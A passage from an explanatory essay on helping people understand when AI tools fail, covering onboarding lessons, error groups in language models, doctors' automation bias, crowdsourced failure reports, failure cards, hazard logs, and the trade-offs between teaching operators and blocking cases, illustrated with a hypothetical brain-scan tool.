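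In each lesson, the learner answers one example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees the rule, the accuracy figures and more pictures from the same group. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier version, learners had to work out the rules themselves, and only half described the groups accurately.

Participants in the main trial decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. About 50 people in each condition judged 20 photographs.

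| Condition | Accuracy | Photos on which people chose the AI's answer | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| The same, after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| No lessons, but advice on screen about when to use the AI | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |
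| Both lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |

Only participants who had the lessons on their own scored significantly higher than those who worked with the AI untaught. Mozannar and colleagues credit the rules, but the evidence is thin. People who had only practised with feedback scored 2.2 points lower than those who had the full lessons, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so practice may account for much of the gain. Reliance is also a poor substitute for accuracy as a measure of success, since participants in the last row chose the AI's answer four times as often as untaught ones but were not significantly more accurate.

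The lessons had no effect in a second trial, in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75% without lessons and 74% with them. People given only the on-screen advice scored 70% and took six seconds longer per question, though the drop in score was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty already. Participants also had less knowledge to fall back on, since they scored only 53% without the AI.

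### Why the lessons failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated that null result. They first asked whether language models have weaknesses worth teaching, and used two measures to decide:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

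For the haemorrhage tool, post-surgical scans have a coverage of 40/58, or 69%, and an error ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. Routine scans have an error ratio of 0.02, so a warning about them would waste people's time. The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time.

On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. A lesson about GPT-4o would be shorter but would leave out almost nine in ten of its errors. If this holds for other models, teaching people a few rules will become less useful as models improve, at least where the remaining errors are scattered.

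The researchers then checked whether software could find these known weaknesses. They scored each method's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and judged that those scoring 3 often left out something important. The method behind the earlier lessons scored between 2.4 and 3.25. A simpler method, asking a language model what all the wrong answers had in common, scored up to about 4.5 but did much worse in some tests. The exam lessons may therefore have failed partly because they described GPT-3.5's weaknesses badly.

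The final trial measured success differently, by how well people predicted when GPT-3.5 would fail. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, looked at exam questions and decided whether they would use the model for each. They then had lessons with the same descriptions as in the earlier trial and looked at the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting failures, and the average improvement was large.

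This is encouraging evidence about belief, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The results also varied greatly by subject. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Similarly, a radiologist who hears that the tool is weak on patients who have had brain surgery might start distrusting it on every patient with a head injury.

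The study did not measure whether people's final answers improved, and they may not have. Suppose a model answers 45% of the questions on a subject correctly and a user working alone answers 40% correctly. If the user learns that the model is usually wrong about that subject and stops using it, they will do worse. Learning where a tool fails raises accuracy only if the operator has something better to turn to, such as a second reader, a reference book or their own skill.

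### General training and supporting evidence

Many employers offer broad courses on AI instead of lessons about one product. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

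The training did not fully protect the doctors, but they might have done worse without it. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, and neither did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 doctors. To find out whether a general course helps, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others to wait.

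Showing the evidence behind a model's answer can also make users rely on it more, even when the answer is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 doctors answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it, compared with 34% without such support. When the doctors had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if the model's answer had a supporting citation, compared with 92% if it didn't.

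Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who is usually right when the doctor and the model disagree. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model is right, among those where exactly one of them is. Doctors end up with the right answer in 0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) of these cases with supporting citations and 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*) without them. The two are equal when *p* is 57%, so the citations help on balance if *p* is higher and do harm if it is lower. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so answers with supporting citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways. A developer that adds citations to make checking easier should still test whether people check more or simply agree more.

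### From an operator's report to a tested failure

Operators can also correct developers' beliefs. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) studies short written reports in which users describe how or why a system got a case wrong. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug after one report, but a single report about a learned model may describe a one-off error, so the developer has to look for a pattern across many reports.

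Deblinder is software that takes people's explanations of an AI system's errors and places related terms near each other on a map. Its developers trained a network to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, and it was over 99% accurate. They showed online workers some of its errors and collected 163 explanations, such as that the frames were rimless. Ten AI practitioners used Deblinder to look for the network's weaknesses, and seven of them suspected thin, clear or missing frames. One practitioner, who worked on self-driving cars, described doing much the same by hand, "usually after the fact instead of before the fact".

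A pattern in the reports is only a hypothesis, because people's explanations may be wrong and the reports, like the incident databases, don't give a failure rate. Deblinder therefore let practitioners test the pattern by running the model on new photographs of the suspected kind, or by editing a photograph, for example darkening clear frames, to see whether the model's answer changed.

The same steps would work for the haemorrhage tool. Suppose radiologists send the company 12 reports of missed bleeds, and nine mention brain surgery. The company collects 100 post-surgical scans and 100 routine ones without checking how the tool did on them. The tool misreads 40 of the post-surgical scans and two of the routine ones, so the weakness is real. The company then splits the post-surgical scans into 50 that show metal clips and 50 that do not. If 36 of the 40 errors are on scans with clips, the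 error rate is 72% with clips and 8% without, so "check scans with metal clips" is a better instruction than "check scans after surgery".

The company can send that instruction to hospitals within days. Retraining the model may take months and can create new errors elsewhere, so the company would have to retest the new version on every important patient group before releasing it. It should also tell the radiologists what it found, since some call workers in Allegheny County stopped reporting errors after receiving replies that mostly defended the score.

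Cabrera and colleagues tested the last step by retraining the glasses detector. For almost every size of original training set, adding 673 images of the kinds the practitioners had identified, such as clear frames and covered faces, improved the detector more than adding 644 ordinary images. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew. They measured overall performance on the usual test photographs, so it is unclear how much the new images reduced the weakness with clear frames.

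Eight of the ten practitioners were doctoral students, and the workers who wrote the reports were not operators. The researchers had also told the workers that each case was an error. Radiologists would not be told which cases were errors, so a company that relied on a reporting button would also need follow-up records, such as later scans of the same patients, to find the failures nobody noticed.

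### Failure cards

Some people who see a system's failures have no technical vocabulary for them and no contact with its developer. For *AI Failure Cards* (2024), Tang, Zhi and colleagues worked with people affected by the housing algorithm that Kuo and colleagues had studied. Two service providers on the research team collected 45 accounts of harm. The team sorted these accounts into seven types of failure, such as a score that relies on a poor stand-in for need, or training data that do not match the people the algorithm scores. The team then turned each type into a fictional story, told as a comic strip because some participants found reading difficult.

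They discussed the cards with 22 people: 11 who had experienced homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. The cards helped people connect their own cases to a general cause. One man who had come from another county realised that the algorithm had scored him wrongly because the local county had no records of him. A worker suggested counting visits from street medical teams like hospital visits, since many homeless people avoid hospitals. A developer could test this by adding those records and checking whether the scores became more accurate.

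No developers took part, however, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had little power to change the algorithm and report no change to it as a result of the workshops. The evidence that participants understood the failures better comes from their own reports, with no test before and after. Block Center's *CommunityAI* describes later uses of the approach in social-work teaching and in designing a chatbot for mental health support workers, but it gives no measurements of the cards' effects. To correct developers' beliefs, someone would have to show them the cards and follow up on what the developers changed.

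### Working together before and after launch

Developers and operators can also find failures together. None of the trials above tested trial runs, hazard logs or update notices, so the benefits given for them in the examples below are estimates.

In a trial run, the tool works on real cases alongside normal practice before anyone depends on it. At first, radiologists read scans as usual, without seeing the tool's answers. A hospital that reads 50 scans per working day would have 1,000 in four weeks, including about 100 post-surgical ones, which is enough to expose the tool's main weakness. Developers and radiologists can write down their predictions beforehand.

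The hospital needs a fair way to settle disagreements. The English hospitals that tried the heart-scan software lacked one, because they mostly followed up the clinicians' findings. In a better trial, a second radiologist would review every disagreement, whether the software or the first radiologist saw the bleed, plus a sample of the scans on which they agreed, because both can be wrong. Reviewing 90 disagreements and 60 other scans at 15 minutes each would take 37.5 hours. The hospital also has to act quickly if the hidden results reveal a bleed that the first radiologist missed.

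A trial that hides the tool's results from radiologists shows how the tool behaves but not how people respond to it. In a second stage, radiologists could record their own reading, then see the tool's answer and record a final reading. Comparing the two readings would show whether they change their minds when they should. The two stages would probably still miss rare failures. A fault that affects one scan in 5,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 scans.

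A hazard log is a running list of known and suspected failures, with the evidence for each and the name of whoever must act. If the developer and the hospital share one, neither can easily assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Three entries for the haemorrhage tool might look like this:

| Failure | Evidence so far | Who acts | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds after brain surgery | Wrong on 40 of 100 scans | Hospital | Senior radiologist rereads these scans |
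| Flags arrive too late on busy nights | 14 reports, no timings | Developer | Record the delay for each flag for a month |
| Possible weakness on one make of scanner | Two reports | Developer | Test 100 scans from that make |

The log should keep suspected failures separate from tested ones, because operators should not change their checks based on two reports. English hospital trusts have few safety officers and would struggle to keep a detailed log for every product. Companies may also be reluctant to record suspicions, but a contract can specify who may read the log and how soon each side must respond to a new entry.

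Updates can make the log's entries wrong. In their 2023 study, Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new behaviour descriptions with every new version, though none of their experiments included an update. The earlier example of an update to the haemorrhage tool suggests how many errors such a notice could prevent. The new version is much better on post-surgical scans but wrong on 30 of 100 routine scans from one make of scanner. Radiologists who keep checking the same scans as before leave about 39 errors in 1,000 scans, and those who switch to checking routine scans from that make leave 16. The notice should therefore list the checks they can drop as well as those they need to add.

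Such notices also have drawbacks. The developer has to repeat its tests on each group of cases, and can warn only about groups it thought to test. If updates arrive weekly, operators will probably stop reading the notices, so it may be better to release fewer updates or to train each new version to keep the previous one's correct answers. A hospital can check whether a notice worked by asking a few radiologists which scans they would now reread.

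### Teaching people or changing the design

All these methods depend on someone remembering the right thing at the right moment. The alternative is to change the system so that an operator's mistaken belief does less harm. For example, the haemorrhage tool could reject post-surgical scans and leave them to a radiologist.

In this example with invented figures, a radiologist reading one of these scans without the tool is wrong 5% of the time, and a full reading takes as long as a careful check. As before, the radiologist has time for 100 full readings or 100 careful checks per 1,000 scans, and catches 90% of the errors in the scans they check.

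| Approach | Errors left in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Every radiologist checks post-surgical scans, as taught | 22 |
| Half do so and half check at random | about 37 |
| The tool refuses all 100 post-surgical scans | 23 |
| The tool recognises and refuses only 80 of them | about 30 |

Teaching does as well as blocking if everyone follows the lesson perfectly, but blocking works better when people forget, are new or are in a hurry. Its weakness is that the software has to recognise the cases it should refuse. If 20 patients' records do not mention their surgery, the tool reads those scans anyway and gets about eight wrong. Radiologists may be less careful with these scans because they assume the tool would have refused any it could not read. Teaching still helps here, because a radiologist who knows about the weakness may spot signs of surgery on the scan itself. If radiologists use their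 remaining 20 checks on these scans, the number of errors left falls from about 30 to about 23.

Blocking also removes correct answers. The hospital loses the tool's 60 correct readings of post-surgical scans and any early warning they gave. In the Thai eye clinics, the system rejected poor photographs, and patients had to travel far to see a specialist. Blocking works well only if there is another practical way to handle the blocked cases.

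A less drastic option is to require the person to approve an action before the system takes it. This is most useful for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. But people approve requests out of habit. Suppose an AI agent asks a programmer for permission 100 times a day, and four requests a month would destroy something important. Over 20 working days, that is one dangerous request in 500. At 15 seconds each, the requests take 25 minutes a day, and the programmer soon learns that they are nearly always safe. If the agent asks only before irreversible actions, say twice a day, and these include the same four dangerous ones, one request in ten is dangerous. The programmer then has good reason to read each request, and doing so takes half a minute a day.

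A confirmation request gives the person a chance to stop a mistake but does not help them recognise it. The request should therefore show what would happen, such as which files would be deleted. Making the action reversible is safer still, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. The person can then recover from a mistake that nobody expected, provided that somebody notices it in time. However, storage costs money, and privacy rules may require prompt deletion. Some actions, such as giving a patient a drug, cannot be reversed.

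The strongest argument for redesign is that people cannot reliably stay alert for failures they seldom see. But a block protects only against failures its developer expected, which is the strongest argument against depending on redesign. Boeing's engineers believed that pilots would handle a false sensor reading, so they did not build in enough protection against one. Moving a safeguard from the operator to the software often means relying on the developer's beliefs instead of the operator's. General limits, such as a maximum drug dose or a delay before a large payment, depend less on either's beliefs because they can contain the damage whatever caused the failure. However, they also delay or block some legitimate actions, such as giving an unusually high dose to a patient who needs it.

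A block can also leave operators knowing less than before. If the tool never reads a post-surgical scan, radiologists never see it fail on one, and new staff may not know why the block exists. They could then ask the company to remove the block as a nuisance. The hospital can guard against this by letting the tool read the blocked scans with its answers hidden and reviewing a sample each month. The results would show staff why the block exists and when an update has made it unnecessary.
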